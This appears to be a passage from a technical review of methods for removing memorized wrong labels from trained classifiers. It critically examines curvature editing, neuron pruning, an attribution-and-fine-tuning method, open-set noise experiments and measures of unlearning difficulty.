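Merullo and colleagues tested the method on a vision transformer with 86 million weights, trained on ImageNet with 10% random labels. This test was considerably larger than most of those on CIFAR-10. They edited the fully connected layers in the model's first and last blocks. For comparison, they also used singular value decomposition to find and remove the weakest directions of the weight matrices, without measuring curvature. All figures are percentages.

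| Model | Mislabeled pictures given the wrong label | Mislabeled pictures given the true class | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy model | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| Weakest directions removed | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |

The curvature edit removed most of the wrong labels and restored the true class for two thirds of the affected pictures. Both edits removed the same share of wrong labels, but only the curvature edit greatly improved accuracy on new pictures, so the number of wrong labels removed is a poor guide to a repair's quality. A model trained on ImageNet without the added noise scored 77.2%, which gives a recovery rate of 46%. Elsewhere in the paper, Merullo and colleagues report an accuracy of 68.7% for the noisy model, which would lower the rate to about 35%.

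Although the curvature estimate is label-free, the edit also depends on knowing some of the wrong labels. Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by trying several combinations and checking how much memorization each one removed. A developer without a list of wrong labels could perhaps choose layers by validation accuracy, but the researchers did not test this.

Low curvature does not always mean harmful memorization. In OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the same kind of edit cut exact recitation of memorized passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Performance on logical reasoning tasks stayed between 95% and 106% of its original level, but the score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. The model also became much worse at recalling uncommon facts. In one arithmetic problem, it repeated the original model's reasoning word for word but then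 added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Arithmetic and rare facts are correct knowledge, but relatively few inputs depend on them, so their directions also look flat on average. An image classifier could lose its ability to recognize rare dog breeds in the same way, and its overall validation accuracy might barely change.

Both this work and that of Doshi and colleagues suggest that weight decay affects how well such repairs can work. In the vision transformers, stronger weight decay usually sharpened the difference between high-curvature and low-curvature directions. A method tuned on one network may therefore do worse on another trained with different settings, even if the wrong labels are the same.

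### When pruning can work

Pruning can repair a noisy model only if the memorizing neurons are few, the developer can identify them, and clean examples make little use of them. Even if each wrong label involves only a few neurons, the total may be large. CIFAR-10 with 10% noise has 5,000 mislabeled pictures. At an average of 5.1 neurons each, separate searches would select about 25,500 neurons, counting repeats, while a small network like ResNet-9 has only a few thousand channels. Unless the pictures mostly share the same few neurons, pruning for all of them would remove a large part of the network. Maini and colleagues measured the damage from removing neurons for one picture at a time, so their results do not show how much the neurons for different pictures overlap.

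Pruning probably works better against backdoor triggers than against random wrong labels or swapped classes, as the earlier results with Selective Synaptic Dampening and Potion suggest.

Even if a developer knows exactly which neurons memorize, removing them can harm the model. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained language models on short stories, some of them repeated many times, and allowed the repeated stories to update only designated neurons. Removing those neurons still made the models worse at predicting new stories, because the other neurons had come to depend on their outputs during training. The damage was greater the longer the models had trained.

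Random wrong labels may be easier to remove than memorized text of this kind. In ordinarily trained models, Ghosal and colleagues could delete memorized random token sequences with less damage than memorized stories, which resemble the rest of the training data. They regard the random sequences as closer to label noise. They also adapted example-tied dropout to language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. All the text trains a shared set of neurons, and each repeated passage has extra neurons of its own. Switching off the extra neurons closed more than half the gap between the loss on repeated and unseen text, and the models predicted new text as well as ordinarily trained ones. As with image classifiers, memorized content could be separated much more cleanly when the model had been trained to keep it in designated neurons.

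## A combined method of attribution, pruning and fine-tuning

*Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an automatic way to find the neurons that respond to noise. The method uses a trained network to divide its own training data into a clean part and a noisy part. It then removes the neurons that best predict which part an example belongs to, and fine-tunes the rest of the network on the clean part. The developer doesn't need a list of bad examples or a set of trusted ones.

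On CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy from 69.44% to 80.20%. However, the noise in these tests was in the images, not the labels, and most of the gain probably comes from the fine-tuning.

### How the method works

The method examines a single fully connected layer of a network that has already trained on all the data.

1. **Attribute.** For each training example, it estimates how much each neuron in the layer contributes to the network's outputs.
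2. **Split.** It sorts the examples into two groups according to these contributions and treats one group as clean.
3. **Regress.** It fits a linear formula that predicts an example's group from the layer's activations.
4. **Prune.** It removes the 15% of neurons with the largest coefficients in that formula.
5. **Fine-tune.** It trains the pruned network on the clean group for 30 epochs, updating either the whole network or only the pruned layer. A penalty keeps the weights close to their values just after pruning.

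Attribution here concerns the neurons' effect on a prediction, not the effect of a training example on the model. Let $h_n$ be the activation of neuron $n$ and $o_d$ the network's output for class $d$. The attribution of the neuron is

$$A_n = \max_d \left| h_n \frac{\partial o_d}{\partial h_n} \right|$$

The product approximates how much the output for class $d$ would change if the neuron were switched off, and the method keeps the largest change over all the classes. An example therefore gets one number for each neuron. (In the journal version, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that they use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input. Their formula and algorithm use a single gradient.)

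To split the examples, the method first rescales each neuron's attributions to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as two overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Cloud $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$, a center $\mu_k$ and a shape $\Sigma_k$. The probability that an example with attributions $a$ belongs to cloud $k$ is

$$\gamma_k(a) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(a \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{2} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(a \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

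where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $a$. With one neuron and two equally common clouds of width 1, centered at 0 and 3, an example at 1 belongs to the first with a probability of 82%. Each example goes to its more probable cloud. Jin and colleagues also tried k-means, a simpler way of forming groups, and found the mixture one or two points better in some cases.

For the regression, let $z$ be 1 for an example in the clean group and 0 for one in the noisy group. The method chooses coefficients $t_n$ and an intercept $u$ to minimize

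$$\sum_{\text{examples}} \left( z - \sum_n t_n h_n - u \right)^2$$

and gives each neuron the score

$$s_n = |t_n| + \lambda |u|$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting. To prune a neuron, it sets the neuron's incoming weights and its bias, the constant added to its weighted sum, to zero.

### A layer with three neurons

Suppose three neurons feed directly into the output layer, which computes raw scores of $2h_1 - h_2 - h_3$ for "cat" and $-h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$ for "dog". The training set has four pictures, two of them grainy.

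| Picture | Activations | Attributions | Group $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | (4, 1, 0) | (8, 2, 0) | 1 |
| Clear dog | (1, 3, 0) | (2, 6, 0) | 1 |
| Grainy cat | (3, 1, 2) | (6, 2, 2) | 0 |
| Grainy dog | (1, 2, 2) | (2, 4, 2) | 0 |

For the clear cat, the first neuron contributes 8 to the cat score and −4 to the dog score, so its attribution is 8.

Four pictures are too few to fit a mixture, so suppose the method has already found the groups in the last column. The regression then has the exact solution $z = 1 - 0.5h_3$, so the neurons' coefficients are 0, 0 and −0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so the method prunes the third neuron first. Removing it doesn't change the outputs for the clear pictures, but for the grainy cat it raises the cat score from 3 to 5 and lowers the dog score from 1 to −1.

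The method should work this way, but a mixture might not find these groups. After rescaling, the clear cat is 2.1 units from the grainy cat and 3.3 units from the clear dog, because two of the neurons distinguish cats from dogs and only one distinguishes grainy pictures from clear ones. A procedure that looks for two groups could easily separate cats from dogs instead of grainy pictures from clear ones. The same could happen on CIFAR-10, with vehicles in one group and animals in the other.

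### The label never enters the split

The attribution formula does not depend on an example's label. If the training set contained the same cat picture twice, once labeled "cat" and once labeled "dog", both copies would have identical attributions and end up in the same group. Self-influence and the loss, by contrast, depend on the label.

A wrong label can still affect the attributions indirectly, by changing the weights during training. But this signal is probably weak. Before the network memorizes the wrong label, the activations for a cat labeled "dog" should resemble those for an ordinary cat, and afterward they may resemble those for an ordinary dog. Jin and colleagues chose a training length at which the network had not yet overfitted, so the mislabeled cat's activations should still resemble an ordinary cat's. Using the attribution for the labeled class instead of the maximum over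 all classes would at least include the label in the calculation.

The method also has no stated rule for deciding which group is clean. A Gaussian mixture numbers its two groups arbitrarily, and Jin and colleagues define the first as the high-quality data. They expect clean examples to have more concentrated attributions, but their algorithm does not check this.

The gradient may not affect the grouping either. If the chosen layer feeds directly into the raw output scores, as in the example, each gradient is a fixed output weight. Each neuron's attributions are then its activations (never negative with ReLU) multiplied by a constant, which the rescaling cancels. In that case, the mixture groups the examples by their activations alone. A standard ResNet-18, the network Jin and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, has only one fully connected layer, which produces the output. They do not specify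 where in the network the layer they pruned is.

### The intercept does not affect the ranking

The regression has one intercept for the whole layer, so the term $\lambda|u|$ adds the same amount to every neuron's score. Changing $\lambda$ therefore does not affect the ranking or which neurons Jin and colleagues remove, although they describe $\lambda$ as balancing the weights against the bias. In the three-neuron case, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 changes the scores to 1, 1 and 1.5, and the third neuron still comes first.

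The absolute value matters more, because a neuron that is active only for clean pictures has a large positive coefficient, and the method removes it as readily as one that is active only for noisy pictures. The coefficients also depend on scale, so if a neuron's activations were ten times smaller, its coefficient would be ten times larger. Jin and colleagues describe rescaling the attributions but not the activations in the regression, so the method may favor removing neurons with small activations for no good reason.

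### Results on pictures and speech

For the main test, Jin and colleagues added noise to half the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-18 for 60 epochs. For the retraining comparison, they trained a new network from scratch for 60 epochs on the images the method judged clean, which may include some noisy ones. They repeated the comparison with smaller training sets. All figures are test accuracies in percent.

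| Model | 50,000 pictures | 25,000 pictures | 12,500 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy model | 69.44 | 61.96 | 56.19 |
| Retrained model | 72.99 | 66.16 | 58.28 |
| Pruned, one layer fine-tuned | 75.08 | 68.18 | 60.67 |
| Pruned, whole network fine-tuned | 80.20 | 72.53 | 61.24 |

The full method beat retraining by 7.2 points with all the data and by 3.0 points with a quarter of it. Jin and colleagues report these margins as 9.29% and 5.05% in their text, but these figures do not match their table.

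They also tested the method on a ten-word subset of Speech Commands, with about 35,000 one-second recordings and a small convolutional network. The noisy model reached 64.20% accuracy, the retrained model 65.37% and the full method 71.21%. Fine-tuning only one layer gave 66.94%, with a reported precision of 76.34% and an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 77.01%. Recall equals accuracy in their CIFAR-10 tests. If the same is true here, at least one of these figures is wrong, because an F1 score cannot exceed the average of precision and recall.

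Fine-tuning the whole network took 14.44 seconds per epoch, compared with 15 for retraining, and ran for half as many epochs. Splitting and pruning added about as much time as two or three epochs of ordinary training, so the method took a little over half as long as retraining, not counting the original 60 epochs. The saving of up to 47% reported in the abstract is per epoch and applies to the version that fine-tunes only one layer.

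### Noisy pictures, not wrong labels

The preprint's abstract describes the CIFAR-10 test as having "injected label noise", but the experiments section states that the tests cover only noise in the features, meaning the pictures and recordings themselves. The journal version has the same contradiction between its abstract, which mentions label corruption, and its experiments section, which limits the tests to feature noise. A figure added in that version confirms that the noise was in the features, as it shows training pictures with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise (random grain). The results therefore provide little evidence about how the method handles wrong labels.

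A network learns something false from a clear picture of a cat labeled "dog", but it still learns something about cats, and about grain, from a grainy picture of a cat labeled "cat". Deleting grainy pictures may therefore throw away useful data.

In the journal version, Jin and colleagues showed this drawback by adding noise to a growing share of the test pictures. With no noise in the test set, the retrained model scored 77.82% and the noisy model 74.01%. With noise in 80% of the test pictures, the retrained model scored 23.61% and the noisy model 28.61%. The retrained model's scores at all noise levels are consistent with an accuracy of about 78% on clear pictures and 10%, the level of guessing, on grainy ones. The full method scored 82.92% without test noise and 35.74% at the highest level. It kept more of the ability to recognize grainy pictures because it had trained on all the grainy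 training pictures before fine-tuning.

### Four rival scores

Jin and colleagues compare their regression with four simpler ways of scoring neurons, which they take from Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*. Each one measures how important a neuron is on a dataset $D$:

- Absolute value: the average of $|h_n|$ over the examples in $D$.
- Root mean square: the square root of the average of $h_n^2$, which gives more weight to large activations.
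- Frequency: the share of examples for which $h_n$ is above zero.
- Standard deviation: how much $h_n$ varies from one example to another.

The score of a neuron is the ratio of its importance on the data to forget, $D_f$, to its importance on the data to keep, $D_r$:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_f, n)}{I(D_r, n) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Unlike the regression, the ratio is high only for neurons that matter more to the unwanted data, so it does not target neurons that respond mainly to clean pictures.

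In the three-neuron case, the first neuron has an average absolute activation of 2 on the grainy pictures and 2.5 on the clear ones, a ratio of 0.8. The second has a ratio of 0.75. The third is active only on grainy pictures, so its ratio is very large, and it also ranks first by root mean square and frequency. But its activation is exactly 2 for both grainy pictures, so its standard deviation there is zero, and pruning by standard deviation would remove the first neuron instead.

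Pochinkov and Schoots designed the scores to remove whole skills from language models, using example texts for the skill to remove and for what to keep. In OPT-6.7B, they reduced accuracy on computer code by about 80%, while accuracy on other text fell by about 20%. The choice of score made little difference in some models and a substantial difference in others. The absolute value was the most reliable overall.

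They also used the method to remove single classes from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9% to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. Five epochs of fine-tuning on the other classes left rocket accuracy at 60.1% and lowered accuracy on those other classes more. Removing rockets is easier than removing label noise, though, because rockets look alike and the developer knows which pictures show them.

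Jin and colleagues applied all four scores to their networks trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, using their own split of the data into examples to forget and examples to keep. The table shows accuracy in percent just after pruning and after fine-tuning the whole network.

| Score | 50,000 pictures | 25,000 pictures | 12,500 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 47.07 → 79.66 | 54.92 → 12.85 | 55.67 → 62.16 |
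| Root mean square | 50.73 → 78.94 | 57.37 → 68.72 | 51.04 → 60.40 |
| Frequency | 54.80 → 78.53 | 61.69 → 27.38 | 25.52 → 61.04 |
| Standard deviation | 41.39 → 79.88 | 55.87 → 70.73 | 47.35 → 62.96 |
| Regression | 24.23 → 80.20 | 17.71 → 72.53 | 10.00 → 61.24 |

With all the data, the regression scores 0.32 points higher than the standard deviation, a difference of 32 of the 10,000 test pictures. (The text gives the difference as 1.32%.) With 12,500 pictures, both the standard deviation and the absolute value do better than the regression, the standard deviation by 1.7 points. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned only the pruned layer on the full dataset, the frequency score did best, with 77.42% against 75.08% for the regression.

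The regression has its largest leads at 25,000 pictures, where the accuracy of two rival methods collapsed. Pruning by frequency left accuracy at 61.69%, almost the same as the noisy model's 61.96%, but fine-tuning then reduced it to 27.38%. Fine-tuning a working network on mostly usable data should not cause such a drop, so something probably went wrong in the training run. This is hard to confirm because Jin and colleagues don't report repeated runs or error ranges.

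### What the drop after pruning means

Pruning by regression cut accuracy from 69.44% to 24.23%, far more than any other method did on the full dataset. The pruning probably removed neurons the network needed for ordinary classification, though Jin and colleagues take the drop as evidence that they found the neurons most affected by noise. By contrast, pruning the memorizing neurons in the small arithmetic networks that learned a rule alongside random answers left accuracy on new sums intact.

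The result was most extreme with the smallest training set, where accuracy after pruning was exactly 10% and precision averaged over the classes was 1%. A network that puts every test picture in the same class would get these figures, because that class has a precision of 10% and the other nine have zero. Fine-tuning then raised accuracy to 61.24%, so the rest of the network evidently still held most of what it had learned, and fine-tuning only had to reconnect it to the output.

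Accuracy after pruning ranged from 24% to 55%, but after fine-tuning on the full dataset, all five scores ended between 78.5% and 80.2%. The choice of neurons to remove seems to have had very little effect on the final result.

### Where the gain probably comes from

Jin and colleagues also varied the strength of the noise while keeping it in half the pictures. The main result above used noise level 8. The last column gives the time for one epoch of fine-tuning the whole network, compared with about 20.5 seconds for an epoch of the original training on all 50,000 pictures.

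| Noise level | Noisy model (%) | Retrained model (%) | Full method (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.28 | 71.27 | 79.34 | 21.86 |
| 3 | 72.20 | 68.55 | 79.66 | 21.53 |
| 4 | 70.79 | 70.58 | 79.04 | 18.55 |
| 5 | 68.18 | 70.74 | 79.54 | 12.69 |
| 6 | 69.92 | 70.39 | 79.23 | 15.59 |
| 7 | 72.92 | 63.07 | 79.25 | 12.12 |
| 8 | 69.44 | 72.99 | 80.20 | 14.44 |
| 9 | 71.50 | 69.86 | 80.06 | 12.21 |

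Retraining on the part judged clean gave lower accuracy than training on everything at five of the eight levels, and averaged about a point lower. Its best result was at level 8. The noisy model's accuracy varied by several points with no trend, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large compared with the 0.32 points between the best two scores.

The time per epoch roughly indicates how many pictures the split kept, and Jin and colleagues also used it to conclude that the separation was incomplete at low noise levels. At level 2, an epoch of fine-tuning took slightly longer than an epoch on the whole dataset, so the split had probably removed almost nothing. The retrained model also scored within 0.01 points of the noisy model, which fits this reading. Yet the full method gained eight points, which can hardly have come from selecting clean data, so the gain must have come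 from the pruning or the additional training.

At higher noise levels the split removed more pictures but was still far from accurate. At level 8, judging by the times, it probably kept about 70% of the pictures. Only half of all the pictures were clean, so at least 29% of those it kept must have been noisy. In another test, with noise in 90% of the pictures, it seems to have kept about 58%, of which at least five sixths must have been noisy. The full method still raised accuracy from 48.96% to 59.24%.

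The additional training is the likelier explanation. The fine-tuned network had seen every picture and trained for 90 epochs in total, compared with 60 for the retrained one. Jin and colleagues do not report their step sizes, but lowering the step size near the end of training often improves accuracy by itself. Accuracy also had plenty of room to improve, since a ResNet-18 retrained on the correctly labeled three quarters of CIFAR-10 reached about 92.5% in the tests of SAP. Elsewhere, fine-tuning on correctly labeled pictures without any pruning recovered most of the accuracy lost to asymmetric label noise.

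### The missing comparisons

Neither version of the paper includes a run with fine-tuning but no pruning, or one that prunes neurons at random, although Pochinkov and Schoots used random pruning as a baseline. Jin and colleagues do not report how many noisy pictures the split caught or how many clean ones it discarded. They added the noise themselves, so they could have counted both without training anything.

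An adequate ablation, meaning a test that switches the parts of a method off one at a time, would need these comparisons:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does more training explain the gain? | The noisy model before and after 30 more epochs on all the data |
| Does the split help? | Fine-tuning on the part judged clean and on a random part of the same size, without pruning |
| Does pruning help? | Fine-tuning on the part judged clean, with and without pruning |
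| Does the choice of neurons matter? | Removing the top 15% by regression and a random 15% |
| How accurate is the split? | Its groups and the record of which examples are noisy |
| Does the method repair label noise? | All of the above with symmetric and asymmetric noise in the labels |

Every run should use the same number of updates and the same step sizes, and the differences should hold over at least five random seeds. Calculating a recovery rate would also require a network trained only on examples known to be clean, and the published results do not include one.

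The comparison with no pruning matters most because the method prunes only one layer, whereas the neurons behind memorized labels were scattered over many layers in the tests to locate them. If fine-tuning alone reached about 80%, a developer could skip the attribution and regression. Jin and colleagues plan to extend the method to convolutional layers and transformers. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

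## When removing the noisy data does not help

Most of the repairs described so far are meant to produce a model that matches one retrained without the mislabeled examples. This is a poor standard when developers have found only some of the bad data, and with open-set noise it may be poor even when they have found all of it.

### Foreign pictures in the training set

Santana and Cordeiro added CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels to the CIFAR-10 training set. In two settings, these foreign images were the only noise. In another, 30% of the images were foreign and a further 30% were CIFAR-10 images with symmetric label noise. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds.

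| Wrong labels / foreign pictures | Noisy model | Retrained model | Fine-tuning | Random relabeling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 30% | 95.11 | 93.77 | 93.31 | 90.46 | 91.86 |
| 0% / 60% | 95.11 | 90.98 | 93.16 | 88.37 | 90.57 |
| 30% / 30% | 89.34 | 75.64 | 81.45 | 89.20 | 89.32 |

Retraining without the foreign pictures lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when they made up 30% of the data and by 4.1 points when they made up 60%. Gradient ascent was the best unlearning method in both settings. It scored 95.03% at 30% because its tiny steps hardly changed the network.

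Santana and Cordeiro give two reasons why deleting a maple labeled "frog" does not help. The image does little harm because it does not contradict the label of any real CIFAR-10 picture. It is also a real photograph, so the network can learn something about images in general from it despite the arbitrary label. Deleting it loses that benefit and shrinks the training set.

### Weak points of the open-set result

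The paper is unclear about what data the noisy models trained on. According to the methods section, foreign pictures replaced some of the CIFAR-10 pictures, but the results section describes them as inserted, with every CIFAR-10 picture keeping its correct label. The running times suggest replacement. Fine-tuning took 0.95 minutes with 30% foreign pictures, the same as with 30% instance-dependent noise, where 35,000 pictures remained. With 60% foreign pictures it took 0.50 minutes, about right for the 20,000 pictures that replacement would leave.

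If the foreign pictures replaced others, the noisy model's accuracy is hard to explain. Its training set had 35,000 correctly labeled pictures in one setting and 20,000 in the other, yet it scored 95.11% both times, which Santana and Cordeiro describe as close to the result of training on clean CIFAR-10. The foreign pictures would have had to make up for the missing ones almost perfectly in both settings. Another possibility is that both figures come from one model trained on all 50,000 clean pictures. The drop after retraining would then show only that training on 20,000 pictures gives lower accuracy than training on 50,000.

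The mixed setting also gave odd results. By the stated rates, it leaves 20,000 clean pictures, as many as the setting with 60% foreign pictures, but retraining reached only 75.64% accuracy, compared with 90.98% in that setting. Fine-tuning, which normally helps against symmetric noise, lowered accuracy by almost eight points. Both results would make sense if some wrong labels had been left in the retain set by mistake, but the paper gives no way to check this.

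Santana and Cordeiro's description of their settings also contains a smaller inconsistency, which is probably a slip in the text. They define each setting by the total noise rate and the share of the noise that consists of wrong labels on CIFAR-10 pictures, and they list shares of one half and one. A share of one means no pictures from outside CIFAR-10, but two columns of their table need a share of zero.

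Even if the figures are right, retraining was at a disadvantage because it ran for the same 200 epochs on fewer pictures. With 20,000 pictures left, the network received about 15,800 updates instead of 39,200. A fairer test would train on the same 20,000 clean pictures with and without the foreign ones, for equal numbers of updates. Until someone runs that test, it is plausible that foreign pictures are harmless, but unproven that deleting them does damage.

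Removing examples with ordinary wrong labels, however, can help. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, a 2024 survey and benchmark, tested label noise that is more likely on some examples than on others. Models trained only on the correctly labeled examples consistently did better on new data than models trained on everything, even though they had less training data.

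### What rare examples are worth

Deleting data can also lower accuracy when a detector flags correct labels as noisy. Detectors tend to flag unusual examples, which may improve accuracy more than the same number of typical examples would.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a theory of why networks memorize wrong labels. He models a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as dogs of one breed seen from one angle, and assumes that a large part of the data comes from rare ones. If the training set has a single picture of a hairless dog, the network has to memorize its label to do well on similar pictures later. One picture is not enough to determine whether the label is right, so a learner that gets close to the best possible accuracy also memorizes some wrong labels.

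Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory with a memorization score. For training example $i$ with label $y_i$, the score is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{predict } y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{predict } y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

They estimated it by training 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. Suppose 95% of the networks that trained on the hairless dog classify it as a dog, and 20% of the others do. The picture's score is then 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. A cat labeled "dog" might score 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97. The score is a form of self-influence, so a detector that sorts by self-influence ranks both pictures near the top.

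About 32% of ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6 points.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorized training pictures that strongly affected particular test pictures of the same class. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test pictures, 774 of which depended strongly on only one training picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs, at most 2% of the dataset, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% over 100 runs. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

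Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the data. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those were similar pictures from different sources.

Later work is mixed:

- *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) removed equal shares of ImageNet from the top or the bottom of a self-influence ranking. Removing the low-scoring, typical examples hurt more. This does not strictly contradict Feldman and Zhang, who compared memorized examples with random ones and used a different estimate, but it does weaken the idea that typical examples are expendable.
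- Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove for a linear model that memorizing rare features can help with test examples that combine them in ways the training data never did. Their experiments with neural networks used simple data.
- Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, argue that memorization hurts when a network relies on a misleading cue. If the network recognizes most dogs by the grass behind them and memorizes the exceptions, its training loss reaches zero and it has no reason to learn what dogs look like.

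### When deletion costs more than it gains

The CIFAR-100 figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a detector has to be. The network classifies similar test pictures correctly 72% of the time when it trains on a rare picture with the correct label, and 45% of the time when it trains without that picture. If a wrong label made the network misclassify all the similar test pictures, deleting it would raise accuracy on them by 45 points, while deleting a correct label would lower it by 27. Deletion would then improve accuracy overall only if more than 37% of the flagged rare labels were wrong. If a wrong label reduced accuracy only to 25%, the break-even share would be 57%.

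In the earlier example with 2% noise, only 27% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the share is probably lower among rare pictures. On these assumptions, automatically deleting flagged rare pictures would do more harm than good. The calculation overstates the typical harm, though, because Feldman and Zhang selected test pictures that depended heavily on one training picture.

With more noise, removing its influence can improve accuracy. Maini and colleagues switched off the memorization neurons in a CIFAR-10 network trained with 10% of its labels wrong. Test accuracy rose, even though the network forgot nearly as many correct labels as wrong ones.

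A better detector would avoid some of the harm. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, built datasets in which they controlled how hard the examples were and how often the labels were wrong. They made examples hard by giving a class fewer pictures, making its pictures more varied, or moving pictures closer to the boundary between classes. Common signals such as the loss rose with both hardness and label noise.

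They found that hard examples of a class move closer together in the network's last layer of activations during training, while mislabeled ones often do not. They therefore score each example by the distance between its activations and the average for its labeled class, measured when training accuracy first reaches 50%. Combining this score with how often the network had predicted the label during training removed wrong labels and kept hard examples better than the other methods they tried. Networks trained on the filtered data also had the highest test accuracy, including on datasets with real label noise.

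Those networks were trained from scratch, so the experiment does not show what happens when an unlearning method receives the wrong examples. Santana and Cordeiro list this as untested. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) states that deleting flagged examples can help even when detection is imperfect, but its experiments assume that every flagged example receives its correct label, so wrongly flagging a correctly labeled example does no harm.

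### Why some examples are harder to unlearn

Two forget sets of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to unlearn. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) measured success with a score they call tug-of-war. They took the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget, retain and test sets, subtracted each difference from 1 and multiplied the results. The score is 1 if the accuracies match on all three sets, and 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.77 if they differ by 20, 2 and 2 percentage points.

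In one experiment, researchers sorted the examples in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by memorization score and formed forget sets of 3,000 with low, medium and high scores. Most methods did worse the more memorized the forget set was, because unlearning a highly memorized example requires changing the model's prediction. By definition, if an example has a score near zero, a network gives about the same prediction whether or not it trained on it. The original model therefore already behaves like the retrained one on such examples, and doing nothing is an acceptable way to unlearn them.

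SalUn and random relabeling showed the opposite pattern. They did well on highly memorized examples and poorly on the rest, because they drove accuracy on ordinary examples below the retrained model's. This fits their good results on label noise, where every example in the forget set was mislabeled. A real detector would also flag ordinary, correctly labeled pictures, and relabeling those at random could do more damage than leaving them out of fine-tuning.

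Entanglement also makes unlearning harder. Let $h$ be the activations that feed the output layer, $m_f$ and $m_r$ their averages over the forget set and the retain set, and $m$ the average over all the data. Zhao and colleagues define the entanglement score as

$$\frac{\text{average}_{D_r} \lVert h - m_r \rVert^2 + \text{average}_{D_f} \lVert h - m_f \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left( \lVert m_r - m \rVert^2 + \lVert m_f - m \rVert^2 \right)}$$

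The score is high when both sets are spread out and their centers are close together. Suppose each example has one activation, with the retain set at −1 and 1 and the forget set at 4 and 6. The score is 2/6.25 = 0.32. If the forget set moves to 0 and 2, the score rises to 2/0.25 = 8.

All the methods did worse with more entangled sets, and the relabeling methods declined most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that teaching a network the wrong class for one picture also shifts its predictions for similar pictures in the retain set.

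A memorized wrong label is likely to cause both problems. When Feldman and Zhang trained only a new output layer on the activations of a finished CIFAR-100 network, 38 training pictures had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. This agrees with the layer-resetting tests described earlier. The trained network already represents a cat labeled "dog" much like a real dog, so training it to stop labeling that cat "dog" could also affect how it classifies real dogs.

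Zhao and colleagues got better results when they split a mixed forget set by memorization score and unlearned the parts in turn. On CIFAR-10, this raised SalUn's tug-of-war score from 0.73 to 0.89. The score was 0.97 when they left the least memorized part alone, used fine-tuning for the middle part and used SalUn for the most memorized part. Splitting the set at random did not help. They did not add wrong labels, so their highly memorized examples were a mix of unusual pictures and any mistakes already in the datasets.

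*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) reviews other signs of difficulty that researchers have found in image classifiers, such as closeness to the decision boundary. But it argues that developers can observe them only after unlearning, and proposes predicting difficulty beforehand from the model's internal workings. Ghosal and colleagues go further, arguing from work on language models that entanglement fundamentally limits any unlearning applied after ordinary training.

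### Recovered accuracy and removed influence

A repaired network can classify new pictures well and still reproduce wrong labels on its training pictures, so Goel and colleagues recommend checking the two separately.

Membership inference is a common test of whether forgotten data still influences a network. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish retained pictures from test pictures by the network's outputs. They then applied it to the forgotten pictures. The share it classifies as unseen should match the share for a retrained network. This test can disagree with measures based on accuracy. Fine-tuning on three random parts of a forget set in turn, instead of on the whole set, lowered the accuracy-based tug-of-war score from 0.85 to 0.71 but brought the membership inference result slightly closer to that of a retrained network.

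For mislabeled pictures, this test probably adds little to a count of the wrong labels the network still predicts. The attack learns to treat high confidence in the given label as a sign that a picture was in the training set. A retrained network gives the label "dog" on a cat picture a probability near zero, so the attack classifies the picture as unseen. It also classifies the picture as unseen when gradient ascent has badly damaged the network.

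A relearning test looks for influence that no longer appears in the network's predictions. The tester briefly trains the repaired network, with few or none of the forgotten examples, and checks whether the old predictions return sooner than they would in a retrained network. Pochinkov and Schoots saw something similar when fine-tuning on other classes partly restored an image classifier's pruned ability to recognize rockets.

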